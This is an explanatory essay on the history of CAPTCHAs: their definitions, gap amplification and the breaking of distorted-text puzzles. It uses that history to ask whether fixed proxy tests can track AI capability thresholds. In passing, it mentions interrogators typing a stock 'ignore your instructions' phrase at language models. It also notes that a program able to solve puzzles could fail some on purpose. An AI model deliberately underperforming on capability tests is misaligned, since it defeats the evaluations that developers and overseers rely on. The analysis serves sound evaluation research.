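# What the history of CAPTCHAs teaches about AI capability thresholds

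## Background on CAPTCHAs and AI capability thresholds

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer can generate and grade, and that most humans pass but current programs fail. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Most people know it as a picture of warped letters to type or a set of photographs to search for traffic lights. Websites have used these tests since the late 1990s to keep out bots, which are programs that fill in forms or send messages in place of a person. Since then, programs have become able to read the letters and label the photographs, and site owners have repeatedly replaced their CAPTCHA designs.

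A poll from November 1999 shows why a website would want a CAPTCHA. Slashdot, a technology news site, asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and recorded each voter's IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet) to prevent anyone from voting twice. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, reports that students at Carnegie Mellon University got around this and wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times. The next day, students at MIT had their own program running. With both programs voting, the poll no longer measured readers' opinions of graduate schools. MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

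Free e-mail services had the same trouble on a larger scale, with bots opening thousands of accounts a minute, many of them for sending spam. Login pages are exposed too, because a program can try every word in the dictionary as a password. One vote, one account or one mistyped password is harmless, and the damage comes from volume. A puzzle that takes a few seconds to solve barely inconveniences an honest visitor, but it stops a program that cannot solve it.

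### Turing's test with a computer as judge

The "Turing test" in the name refers to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine, and both try to pass for the human.

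According to Robinson's *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (2002), Turing also predicted that within about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would identify them correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. These numbers are only part of the forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, though people often mistake them for the test's pass mark. Robinson, writing just after the fifty years had ended, judged that Turing had been wrong, at least about the timing.

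A language model has passed a version of Turing's test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side, then picked the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators picked it over the real person 73% of the time. With only a bare instruction to pass as human, the same model was picked 36% of the time, so whether it won most of its games depended on a few lines of prompt. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, was picked 23% of the time. Interrogators were therefore right about ELIZA 77% of the time, not far above the 70% that Turing had expected to take half a century of progress.

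Like the Turing test, a CAPTCHA is meant to tell humans and machines apart, but website owners want machines to fail, whereas Turing's test treats a machine's pass as progress. The judge is a program instead of a person, so it can test any number of visitors at any hour. The test can also use pictures or sounds instead of conversation.

Replacing the human judge with a program makes the test less flexible. Turing's interrogator can ask anything and follow up on an odd answer. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or typed a stock phrase telling a language model to ignore its instructions. Few interrogators tried these approaches, but the rules already allowed them. A program that grades its own puzzles can use only the kinds of question its designers built into it, and it needs to have the right answer beforehand.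 If machines get better at those kinds of question, the CAPTCHA stays the same until somebody redesigns it.

### How the puzzles began

The idea of using a Turing test to control access seems to have started with the computer scientist Moni Naor. In his unpublished manuscript *Verification of a human in the loop*, which later writers date to 1996, he proposed that a web service should pose a problem before it processes a request. Humans should find the problem easy, and the best known programs should fail on a "non-negligible fraction" of instances. Von Ahn and colleagues credit the manuscript with the first mention of the idea, but add that Naor offered no actual test or formal definition.

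The first working system came from AltaVista, one of the main search engines of the 1990s. AltaVista let anyone submit a web address to its index, and it ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it. Some site owners exploited this by creating thousands of pages that linked to their own and writing programs to submit them all. *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis* (Baird and Popat, 2002) recounts how Andrei Broder and colleagues, at a research laboratory of the Digital Equipment Corporation, devised a filter against this in 1997. Anyone submitting an address first had to retype the text in an image designed to defeat optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns pictures of print into text. According to *The Surprising Secrets Behind Those CAPTCHA Images*, the team found OCR's weak points by reading their office scanner's manual, which explained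 how to make a page easier for the software to read, and they did the opposite in their images.

Abadi, Bharat and colleagues (2001) describe the procedure in their patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*. The server generates a short string of random characters, renders them in different fonts, stretches and rotates them, lets some overlap, and places them over a confusing background such as a maze. The visitor types the characters, and the request goes through only if they match the original string within a time limit. A spoken version adds noise to synthesised speech. The inventors wrote that the string's length should depend on the processing power of available computers, and that eight characters and five minutes seemed sufficient "at this time", so the difficulty was provisional from the start. They also described a cruder predecessor, an online poll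 that Digital ran during the 1996 election season. It showed an American flag at a random spot on the screen, and each voter had to click on it before giving an opinion.

Broder told Robinson that the AltaVista filter cut spurious entries by 95% as soon as the company added the puzzle. Broder helped invent the filter, so his figure is not independent, and the opposition was weak. Von Ahn and colleagues note that the design targeted only off-the-shelf OCR, not programs written to defeat it.

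Eran Reshef, Gil Raanan and Eilon Solan have a rival claim to AltaVista's as the first. On 11 December 1997, before AltaVista applied for its patent, they filed a provisional US application for a way of verifying that a human is using a computer system. They were mainly concerned with login pages. In *Method and system for discriminating a human action from a computerized action*, Reshef, Raanan and Solan (2005) calculate that a program making a thousand attempts a second can try every six-digit PIN in 1,000 seconds. Locking the account after a few wrong guesses does not help much, because an attacker can then lock out the rightful owner. Requiring a new puzzle with every attempt removes the program's speed advantage. If the puzzle consists of six distorted letters, a program that cannot read them has one chance in 26⁶, or about 309 million, of guessing right. The inventors also suggested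 puzzles using spoken words, pictures of objects and questions in plain language. However, this text comes from a version they filed in 2004, so it is weak evidence of how much they had worked out in 1997.

The name and theory of CAPTCHAs came from Carnegie Mellon. In September 2000 Udi Manber, the chief scientist of Yahoo, told computer scientists there that companies were sending programs into Yahoo's chat rooms to talk to people and advertise products or collect personal information. Other programs were signing up for hundreds of free accounts. Manuel Blum, a cryptographer, took up the problem with Luis von Ahn, then a doctoral student, and John Langford. They did not know of AltaVista's filter. According to Baird and Popat, the group wanted a test that a machine could generate and grade, that people would find quick and easy, and that would accept virtually all humans and reject virtually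 all machines. It should also resist attack "for many years even as technology advances", even if the designers publish exactly how it works. The "Public" in the name refers to this openness, which allows an attacker to know everything except the random choices behind a particular puzzle.

One of the group's designs, Gimpy, displayed seven words from an 850-word dictionary, warped and overlapping, and the user had to type any three. Manber feared that Gimpy would put off too many customers, so Yahoo adopted a simpler but weaker version, E-Z Gimpy, which showed a single distorted word.

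Account abuse at Yahoo kept rising anyway. Manber told Robinson that it was unclear whether the abusers were solving the puzzles or getting around them, and that at least some companies seemed to be using people who opened accounts for hours a day. A solver is whatever attempts a CAPTCHA for someone who wants to get past it, whether a program, an AI agent (a model that can operate a web browser or other software by itself) or a hired person. The website receives only the answer, so its operators have to guess which kind of solver produced it.

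### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most powerful models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each write the policy for their own models. A threshold might be the point where a model could seriously help someone with basic scientific training develop a biological weapon, or where it could break into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. The company releases a model below the threshold with its ordinary precautions, but has committed to do more once a model reaches it, such as guarding the model's files more closely against theft, blocking certain kinds of request, or delaying release until those measures are in place.

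To apply a policy like this, someone has to determine which side of the line a model falls on. Developers cannot tell what a model is able to do by inspecting the numbers that make it up, and no responsible company would test for a dangerous ability by helping an amateur build a weapon. They rely instead on proxy tests, whose results stand in for an ability that is not measured directly. For example, the model might answer written questions about laboratory work or attack a practice network. If it does badly, the developer may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and that ordinary precautions are enough. That conclusion is only as reliable as the connection between the score and the ability, which may change from one model to the next.

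When a visitor gets a CAPTCHA's letters wrong, the website treats the visitor as a program, on the assumption that people can read warped letters and programs cannot yet. The people at Carnegie Mellon wanted tests that would last for many years, although Blum told Robinson that there was probably nothing intellectual that humans can do and computers cannot. These views are compatible if the tests work for many years and then fail. Unless someone changes it, a CAPTCHA is a fixed-difficulty test, meaning that its items and pass mark stay the same while the systems that take it improve. Many of the proxy tests behind capability thresholds also have fixed difficulty, but they are much newer than CAPTCHAs, which have been used against improving programs since 1997. The history of CAPTCHAs may therefore help show whether such a test can tell us for long what a machine can do.

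## The gap between humans and machines that a CAPTCHA relies on

A CAPTCHA relies on a human-machine gap, the difference between the human pass rate and the best program's pass rate on the same test. In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues defined CAPTCHAs mathematically in terms of this gap and worked out what a website can do when the gap is small.

The Carnegie Mellon group borrowed their approach from cryptography. Nobody has proved that factoring a 1,024-bit number must take an unreasonable amount of time. Cryptographers assume it does because the published methods are too slow, and then try to prove that anyone who broke a particular system could also factor the number, a kind of proof called a reduction. The group wanted a reduction for puzzles, showing that any program that passes a CAPTCHA could also solve a problem that had defeated AI researchers. They saw no way to prove outright that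 programs cannot pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes.

### The 2003 definitions

The first definition is of success, the probability that a test V accepts an entity A, which may be a human or a program. As the "Public" in the name implies, A may know everything about V except its random choices. Von Ahn and colleagues illustrate this condition with a test they reject. The tester owns a large secret book, shows either a paragraph from the book or one written by a program, and asks whether it makes sense. This might have worked in 2003, when no program could write a whole paragraph that made sense. But anyone who got hold of the book could write a program that passed by looking up the answers, without being any better at language.

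A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the human population succeeds with probability greater than β. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95% of people must each pass more than 90% of the time. Only measurement can establish this, and the result depends on who takes part. Colour-blind people, for instance, may do badly on a test that requires them to tell colours apart.

An AI problem is a triple (S, D, f). For Yahoo's distorted words, S is the set of images the puzzle program could produce, D gives the probability of each image, and f matches each image to the right word. The problem counts only if some fraction of humans can answer correctly with a probability above a chosen level δ.

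A program is a (δ, τ) solution to the problem if it always finishes within time τ and gives the right answer with probability at least δ. For example, a program that reads half of the distorted words correctly and never takes more than ten seconds on a word is a solution with δ = 0.5 and τ = 10 seconds. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and the AI community agrees that it is hard to find one.

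An (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA is an (α, β)-human executable test with a reduction to a hard AI problem. If any program passes the test with probability greater than η, someone can use that program as a component to build a (δ, τ) solution to the problem. A program's pass rate is therefore remarkable only above η, where it means the program has done something that AI researchers considered out of reach.

For a puzzle like Yahoo's the reduction is trivial, because passing the test and solving the problem are the same task. The reduction is less obvious for MATCHA, a test the group designed to show how one can work. The visitor sees two pictures, the second of them distorted, and says whether they show the same original. A correct "yes" passes the test, a correct "no" brings up a new pair, and any mistake means failure. The AI problem behind MATCHA is to find which picture in a known collection a distorted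 image came from. Someone with a good MATCHA program could use it to compare the distorted image with every picture in the collection, then choose at random among the matches.

Von Ahn and colleagues prove that if the program's success rate on MATCHA is greater than η, and the collection holds n pictures, this method finds the right one with probability at least η/(1 + 2n(1 − η)). For 1,000 pictures and η = 0.99, that minimum is about 4.7%, compared with 0.1% for guessing blindly among equally likely pictures. At η = 0.999 it rises to 33%. Success on the puzzle therefore guarantees only limited success on the problem unless the program is nearly perfect.

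### What "hard" means

Both parts of the definition of "hard" depend on the date, because "no current program" refers to the programs of a particular year and the AI community's opinion can change. A test can therefore stop being a CAPTCHA even if the test itself stays the same.

The group compared their assumption with P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find. They conceded that their assumption was more questionable, since many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They thought it might hold up better than the assumption that factoring is hard, because a large quantum computer could factor the numbers that cryptographers depend on.

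CAPTCHAs also had less of a track record than cryptographic assumptions. Cryptographers publish their assumptions so that others can attack them, and come to trust the ones that survive. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet published puzzles of their kind as exact challenges to AI and security researchers, so there was no way to tell whether the puzzles would last. They hoped researchers would try to break CAPTCHAs, and argued that a break would at least produce a useful advance in AI.

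### Widening the gap by repetition

A website can start with a small gap. If the best program passes a puzzle 10% of the time, the site can require two passes in a row, which the program will manage only 1% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues call this gap amplification, and they prove that a designer can widen any gap in favour of humans, however small, to as close to 1 as they like.

Asking for an unbroken run of passes is hard on people, though. Take a puzzle that humans pass 93.3% of the time and the best program 40% of the time. Five in a row would cut the program to about 1%, but it would also turn away 29% of humans. It works better to set more puzzles and forgive a few mistakes. The new test consists of m puzzles, and it accepts anyone who passes more than k of them. If each human passes a single puzzle with probability β, each program passes with probability η, and ε is the error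 rate that the designer will tolerate, then m and k have to satisfy two conditions:

Σ C(m, i) βⁱ (1 − β)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≥ 1 − ε

Σ C(m, i) ηⁱ (1 − η)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ ε

Both sums run from i = k + 1 to m, and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i puzzles out of m. The first sum is the chance that a human passes more than k puzzles, and the second is the same chance for a program. The 2003 paper prints the second sum as running from 0 to k, which must be a mistake, because that would be the chance that the program fails. The best choice is the smallest m for which some k satisfies both conditions.

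The number of puzzles grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/ε)/(β − η)². Cutting the tolerated error rate ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the count by only about 1.5, while halving the gap β − η roughly quadruples it. The table below assumes a target of accepting at least 99% of humans and at most 1% of programs, with ten seconds allowed for each puzzle. It uses pass rates from recent tests of people and AI agents, with the best program's measured rate as η.

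| Human pass rate | Program pass rate | Puzzles | Passes needed | Humans accepted | Programs accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.3% | 40% | 13 | 10 | 99.1% | 0.8% | 2 minutes |
| 94.1% | 71.7% | 57 | 49 | 99.4% | 0.9% | 10 minutes |
| 93.3% | 90% | about 1,500 | about 1,380 | about 99% | about 1% | over 4 hours |

The first two rows are exact, and the third uses the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. From the first row to the third, the gap shrinks to a sixteenth of its size and the number of puzzles rises more than a hundredfold.

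A test of 1,500 puzzles still satisfies the formal definition of a CAPTCHA, which limits how long a program may take but not how long a person may. Von Ahn and colleagues remark that a CAPTCHA that takes people a long time is probably useless in practice. Few visitors would spend even two minutes on puzzles to open an e-mail account, so a website can use far fewer puzzles than the definition allows. A 1% pass rate also doesn't keep every program out. A program that makes 10,000 attempts at the thirteen-puzzle test will get through about 80 times, although it has to answer 130,000 puzzles.

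Once the program's pass rate reaches the human rate, the website can no longer separate the two by requiring more than k correct answers out of m puzzles, whatever m and k are. If the program is more likely than a human to pass one puzzle, it is also more likely to pass more than k out of m. Rejecting visitors who do too well wouldn't help, because a program that can solve the puzzles can also get some wrong on purpose.

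By 2003, programs had already caught up with humans on some puzzles. The Carnegie Mellon group had earlier built a test from Mikhail Bongard's visual puzzles, which ask what distinguishes one set of drawings from another. In a 2003 paper, the group reported that programs now solved these puzzles more often than humans did.

### When the rounds are not independent

These calculations assume that rounds are independent, meaning that passing or failing one puzzle does not change the chance of passing the next. For this reason, von Ahn and colleagues specify that the test makes fresh random choices every time. A website could easily violate the assumption. Suppose that the program with the 40% pass rate solves every puzzle of some types and none of the others. If the site picks one type at random for each visitor and sets thirteen puzzles of that type, the program will pass all thirteen in 40%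 of sessions, the same rate as with a single puzzle.

The human pass rate can mislead in a similar way, because it is usually an average over many people. If 90% of people solve 98% of the puzzles and the other 10% solve 51%, the average is 93.3%, as in the first row of the table. Under the rule of ten passes out of thirteen, nearly everyone in the large group gets in, but only about 5% of the small group does. The test therefore accepts just over 90% of people, instead of the 99% it would accept if everyone solved 93.3% of the puzzles.

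The formal definition avoids this mistake by keeping α and β separate. Repetition raises the success of the people who already pass more often than β, but it doesn't change α, their share of the population. If the small group consists of people with poor eyesight, thirteen puzzles will shut them out far more reliably than one would. Tiredness also works against people, since someone may be less careful on their fiftieth puzzle than on their first.

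### Longer keys and harder puzzles

In cryptography, a defender facing a stronger attacker can usually keep the same method and raise a security parameter, a number such as key length, to make an attack harder by a predictable amount. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number that is the product of two primes, and the key length is the length of that number in bits. Von Ahn and colleagues write that if an adversary can factor 1,024-bit numbers, "we can use 2048-bit integers instead". They found no equivalent for AI problems and offered gap amplification as a rough substitute.

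Making a CAPTCHA longer by repeating puzzles is a poor substitute for lengthening an RSA key, because the extra work falls on the visitor instead of the defender's computer. A longer key also keeps helping as attackers' computers get faster, while repetition stops helping once machines match humans on a single puzzle.

Other adjustments to a CAPTCHA also tend to disappoint. Lengthening the string, as AltaVista's engineers had in mind, defends well against guessing but does little to stop a program that reads characters accurately. If a program reads each character correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a string of eight right 92% of the time and a string of sixteen right 85% of the time. A designer can also warp the letters further, but no formula predicts how much a given amount of warping will lower the pass rate of a program or a person.

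For RSA, such formulas exist. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a 2,048-bit key takes roughly ten billion times as much effort to break as an 862-bit one, assuming that factoring methods stay as they are and nobody builds a large enough quantum computer. Cook made the estimate after Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had set a new record by factoring RSA-260, an 862-bit number from a set used to measure how secure RSA is. Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, then used the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896. Weis posted the two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026), so anybody can multiply them and check.

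Key lengths also become less secure over time, but a defender can estimate beforehand how much work an attacker's next step will take. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that factoring a 928-bit number would take about 2.4 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, a 1,024-bit number about 30 times as much, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. These extrapolations leave out practical matters such as memory. Even if the last figure were a thousand times too high, 2,048-bit keys would still be far out of reach of the methods that broke RSA-896. The record is also well below the key lengths in use, so defenders get warning before those keys fail. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers behind an earlier record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are necessary to update recommended key sizes. Standards bodies can schedule the retirement of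 a key length years ahead.

The dates of factoring records are much less predictable than the amounts of work they require. According to *Integer Factoring Records*, the record rose from 576 bits in December 2003 to 768 bits in 2009, then by only 27 more bits, to 795, by December 2019. The two records of September 2026 were 34 bits apart. In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues expected that 1,024-bit numbers would eventually be factored, and cited a design for a ten-million-dollar machine that could do it. By December 2026 nobody had publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA challenge number, though keys of that length had become considerably weaker. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had found cheaper ways to factor these keys and to forge signatures with them. Factoring has so far stayed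 hard for longer than reading distorted words, which von Ahn and colleagues thought might be the safer assumption.

A better attack can also change how much security each extra bit adds. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security expert Schneier (2026) inferred from advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that the problem lay in elliptic-curve cryptography, an alternative to RSA that uses shorter keys. A source he considered reliable then told him that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word to mean weaker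 than expected, so attackers may still be unable to read anyone's messages.

The agency advised moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. A website also replaces the underlying problem when its CAPTCHA fails. The replacement may have a weaker security parameter than people thought, because they can predict the parameter's effect only against the best attack anyone has found. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on the type of problem behind several post-quantum standards. At the sizes now in use, the attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. But if users scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more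 slowly than cryptographers had believed.

### Breaks that come later

CAPTCHAs have one advantage over encryption, a point von Ahn and colleagues credit to an anonymous reviewer. A visitor has to answer a CAPTCHA soon after it appears. If somebody writes a program next year that solves this year's puzzles, it cannot vote in a poll that has already closed, and the website can switch to different puzzles for later polls.

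A CAPTCHA only has to withstand the programs that exist on the day somebody takes it. Encrypted messages may have to stay secret for decades, and an attacker can store them until a method of reading them turns up, so cryptographers have to choose a key that will withstand future attackers. In an announcement that Schneier quotes, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

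This helps a website only if its operators notice the break and have another puzzle ready. Until they notice, the program can keep opening accounts, and those accounts remain after the puzzle changes. Finding a replacement is also difficult, because a computer has to produce the new puzzles along with their answers. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a CAPTCHA based on understanding text, partly because blind people cannot use one made of pictures. They could not see how to build it, since programs were about as good at judging whether a text made sense as at writing one. A program that could write suitable questions could probably have answered them too. Distorted words avoid this difficulty because the computer starts with the word and then distorts it, so it already has the answer.

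## How text and image puzzles were broken, 1997 to 2024

AltaVista's 1997 filter only had to defeat the OCR software then on sale. EZ-Gimpy, the single distorted word that Yahoo adopted some time after Manber's talk in September 2000, also had to defeat programs written specifically to read it. In November 2002, *Up to the Challenge*, an article in the mathematics newspaper SIAM News, described a Berkeley program that could read EZ-Gimpy, at most a little over two years after Yahoo adopted it. The puzzle's designers had assumed that no program could pick out a word once they had warped it and laid it over a cluttered background.

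This was a break, a demonstration that a program can pass a CAPTCHA often enough to defeat its purpose. Over the next two decades, researchers broke most of the text, audio and photograph puzzles they tried.

### Reading words in clutter

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, who worked on computer vision, developed the Berkeley program. Their paper, *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), treated EZ-Gimpy as a problem of finding known objects in a messy picture. For a point on a letter's outline, the program recorded roughly how far away and in which directions the rest of the outline lay. This record changes little when the letter bends, so the program could compare it with records from clean letters.

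The program first made a quick comparison at a few points to list the letters that might be present. It then threw out every combination that did not spell one of EZ-Gimpy's 561 words, and compared the remaining words with the image in detail. It got 158 of 191 puzzles right, or 83%. Another version, which looked for whole words instead of letters, got 176 right, or 92%. Mori and Malik could make as many test images as they wanted because the Carnegie Mellon group had published the code that generated the puzzles.

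Gimpy was harder because the clutter around each word consisted of other words. Each image that Mori and Malik tested held ten words in overlapping pairs. The whole words were easy to read, but a single letter cut out of one was almost impossible to identify. Their program shortlisted possible words from the first or last two letters, guessed one word of a pair, removed its outline and read what was left. It named three correct words in 33% of the 24 images they tried, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 55%. Even 16% would be far too high for Gimpy to keep bots out, and Mori and Malik judged it ineffective too.

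A year later Moy and colleagues, in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs* (2004), raised the pass rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99%. They also solved 78% of puzzles from Gimpy-r, a four-letter variant.

### From reading letters to finding them

In August 2004 Yahoo introduced a new puzzle that used random letters and digits, so a dictionary no longer helped attackers. It also added lines and arcs that ran into the characters. By the end of the year, Kumar Chellapilla and Patrice Simard of Microsoft had a program that passed it 45.7% of the time.

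Chellapilla and Simard wanted to know which tasks machine learning was still bad at, and CAPTCHAs (also called "human interaction proofs") looked like a ready-made collection of them. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), they applied the same method to six CAPTCHAs in use on the web. For each, they labelled 2,500 examples by hand, wrote a fairly simple routine to locate the characters, and trained a neural network to identify them.

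Locating the characters is called segmentation, and naming them is called recognition. If a program segments a share s of the puzzles correctly, and then reads each character correctly with probability r, it passes a puzzle of n characters with probability s × rⁿ. Chellapilla and Simard reported both parts for each scheme:

| Scheme | Segmented correctly | Each character read correctly | Average length | Puzzles passed |
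|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, new puzzle | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The rate for EZ-Gimpy is far below Mori and Malik's 92%, partly because Chellapilla and Simard chose not to use the dictionary. More importantly, the reading column varies much less than the segmentation column. Google's puzzle was about as hard to read, letter by letter, as EZ-Gimpy. It held up better because its letters often touched and sat on a curved line, so the program seldom found where one ended and the next began. The program would have passed about 48% of Google's puzzles with perfect segmentation, but only 10.2% with perfect reading.

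Chellapilla and Simard gave several reasons why segmentation is hard for a program. The program has to try to recognise a character at many places in the image, most of which contain none. It has to reject the other shapes it finds, but these vary too much for any set of training examples to cover. It then has to choose among the remaining candidates. If 20 shapes look like characters and only 8 are real, there are 125,970 ways to pick 8.

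The designers therefore proposed puzzles with extra arcs that could pass for pieces of letters. Microsoft used a similar design for Hotmail registrations. The designers now assumed that programs could read characters but not find them, and that people could do both.

The following year, Microsoft researchers tested the part about reading. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) showed isolated characters to 44 employees of a large software company and to a neural network. They ran seven experiments, each using a different kind of distortion or clutter, and raised the level well past anything a website would use. When they rippled the strokes of each letter, people read the letters well up to level 40 and badly from level 60. The network's accuracy was still above 99.5% at level 60 and above 96% at level 80.

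In all seven experiments the network did at least as well as the people, and its lead was largest when the distortion was severe. Distorting the letters further would therefore block people before it stopped programs. The comparison favored the network, which had trained on 90,000 characters in each experiment, all in one font, while the people had no practice. But someone attacking a CAPTCHA can also collect training examples, so this was the right comparison for a website.

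Segmentation, the task of separating the characters, remained hard for computers, and the researchers told designers to rely on it. A companion paper, *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005), described an arms race in which the puzzles were getting harder for real users while attackers got better at solving them. The arcs Microsoft added to its own puzzles to prevent segmentation worked for about four years, until Jeff Yan and Ahmad El Ahmad published a method for defeating them in 2008.

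### One program for many schemes

By 2011 most large websites had tried to make the characters in their CAPTCHAs hard to separate. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tested how well this had worked, using puzzles from 15 popular sites and services. As far as they knew, nobody had reported breaking the puzzles from any of the 15. They ran a tool called Decaptcha on 1,000 puzzles from each, none of which had been used to train it.

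Decaptcha broke 13 of the CAPTCHAs it was tested on. Its pass rates ranged from 2% on the social network Skyrock to 93% on the file-sharing site Megaupload, with 25% on Wikipedia and 43% on eBay. It broke seven of the 13 without a new algorithm, so an attacker no longer had to develop a new method for every site.

Busy backgrounds gave the least protection. The games company Blizzard printed its text over screenshots from its games, but the text had to stand out for people to read it, and that contrast let Decaptcha isolate the letters and pass 70% of the time. Lines through the text and overlapping letters worked better, although designers often weakened the overlap by making the text predictable in other ways. eBay, for example, always used six digits of about the same width, so Decaptcha could estimate where to separate them even when it could not detect the gaps.

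Decaptcha failed on every puzzle from Google and from reCAPTCHA, a Google-owned service that supplied CAPTCHAs to other websites. Google's scheme, which had been in use for more than four years, overlapped its letters and varied their number and width. Bursztein and colleagues recommended that other designers do the same.

The advice did not hold for long. In 2012 another team solved 40.4% of reCAPTCHA's 2011 puzzles with a method tuned closely to its distortions. In *The End is Nigh* (2014), Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues dropped the assumption that a program must separate the characters before reading them. Their program marked every plausible place to cut the image, scored each possible piece by how closely it resembled a known character, and chose the cuts that gave the best overall reading. Chellapilla and Simard had sketched much the same idea in 2004 but had no results for it.

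The 2014 program broke all eight schemes that the team tried, using the same settings throughout and fewer than 1,000 training puzzles per scheme. Its best success rates ranged from 5.33% on Yahoo to 55.22% on the Chinese search engine Baidu. With a few changes to reduce computation, it took about six seconds per puzzle on an ordinary laptop.

Two of the sites had redesigned their puzzles between 2011 and 2013. reCAPTCHA made its distortions more aggressive, but the program's pass rate barely changed, going from 22.67% on the old version to 22.34% on the new one. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the pass rate rose from 38.68% to 55.22%.

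The team also tested whether designers could defend the puzzles by squeezing the letters closer together. When the letters overlapped enough to push the program's pass rate close to zero, people passed less than 20% of the time. The segmentation argument had depended on people being much better than programs at finding letters, and with overlapping text they were no longer better by a useful margin. On the web page for their 2011 paper, Bursztein and colleagues now warn that its attack techniques and design guidelines are both obsolete.

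### Neural networks and the end of distorted text

The highest pass rate on text puzzles came from Google researchers who were trying to read house numbers in street photographs so that the company could place buildings on its maps. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a single neural network that takes in the raw image and outputs the whole number, with no separate step for finding the digits. On a public collection of house numbers, it got 96.03% of them completely right. Human operators got about 98% right, and the network could match that if it gave no answer in the few cases where its confidence was lowest. Google used the method to transcribe close to 100 million numbers.

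The team then trained a similar network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text. Each of the 100,000 test images showed one of the two words in a puzzle, and the network read 99.8% of the images correctly.

The 99.8% is far above the 22% in *The End is Nigh*, but the two programs had very different resources. Google's network learned from millions of reCAPTCHA images, which Google could get far more easily than an outsider because it ran the service. An outsider would have had to collect the images and pay people to label them. The 22% is closer to what an outsider could do on a small budget, while the 99.8% shows that a program with enough examples could solve the puzzle almost every time. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that this result did not weaken reCAPTCHA as a whole, because the service also used other evidence about each visitor, but they conceded that distorted text alone had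 become much less useful as a test.

In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues hoped that attempts to break CAPTCHAs would advance AI. In this case, the advance came instead from map-making, and reCAPTCHA's text was an additional test of how widely the method applied.

Vicarious, an AI start-up in California, also announced in 2013 that it could solve text CAPTCHAs. The company quoted its co-founder D. Scott Phoenix as calling this "distinctively human act of perception" a first for machines, although a program by Mori and Malik had read Yahoo's puzzles a decade earlier. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George, Lehrach and colleagues, 2017) gave the details four years later in *Science*. The model represents an object's outline separately from its surface and background, a design based on findings about the visual cortex. It can therefore learn what a letter looks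 like from a few clean examples and recognise it when other letters cover part of it.

According to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), one model passed 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Models tuned to a single style passed up to 90%.

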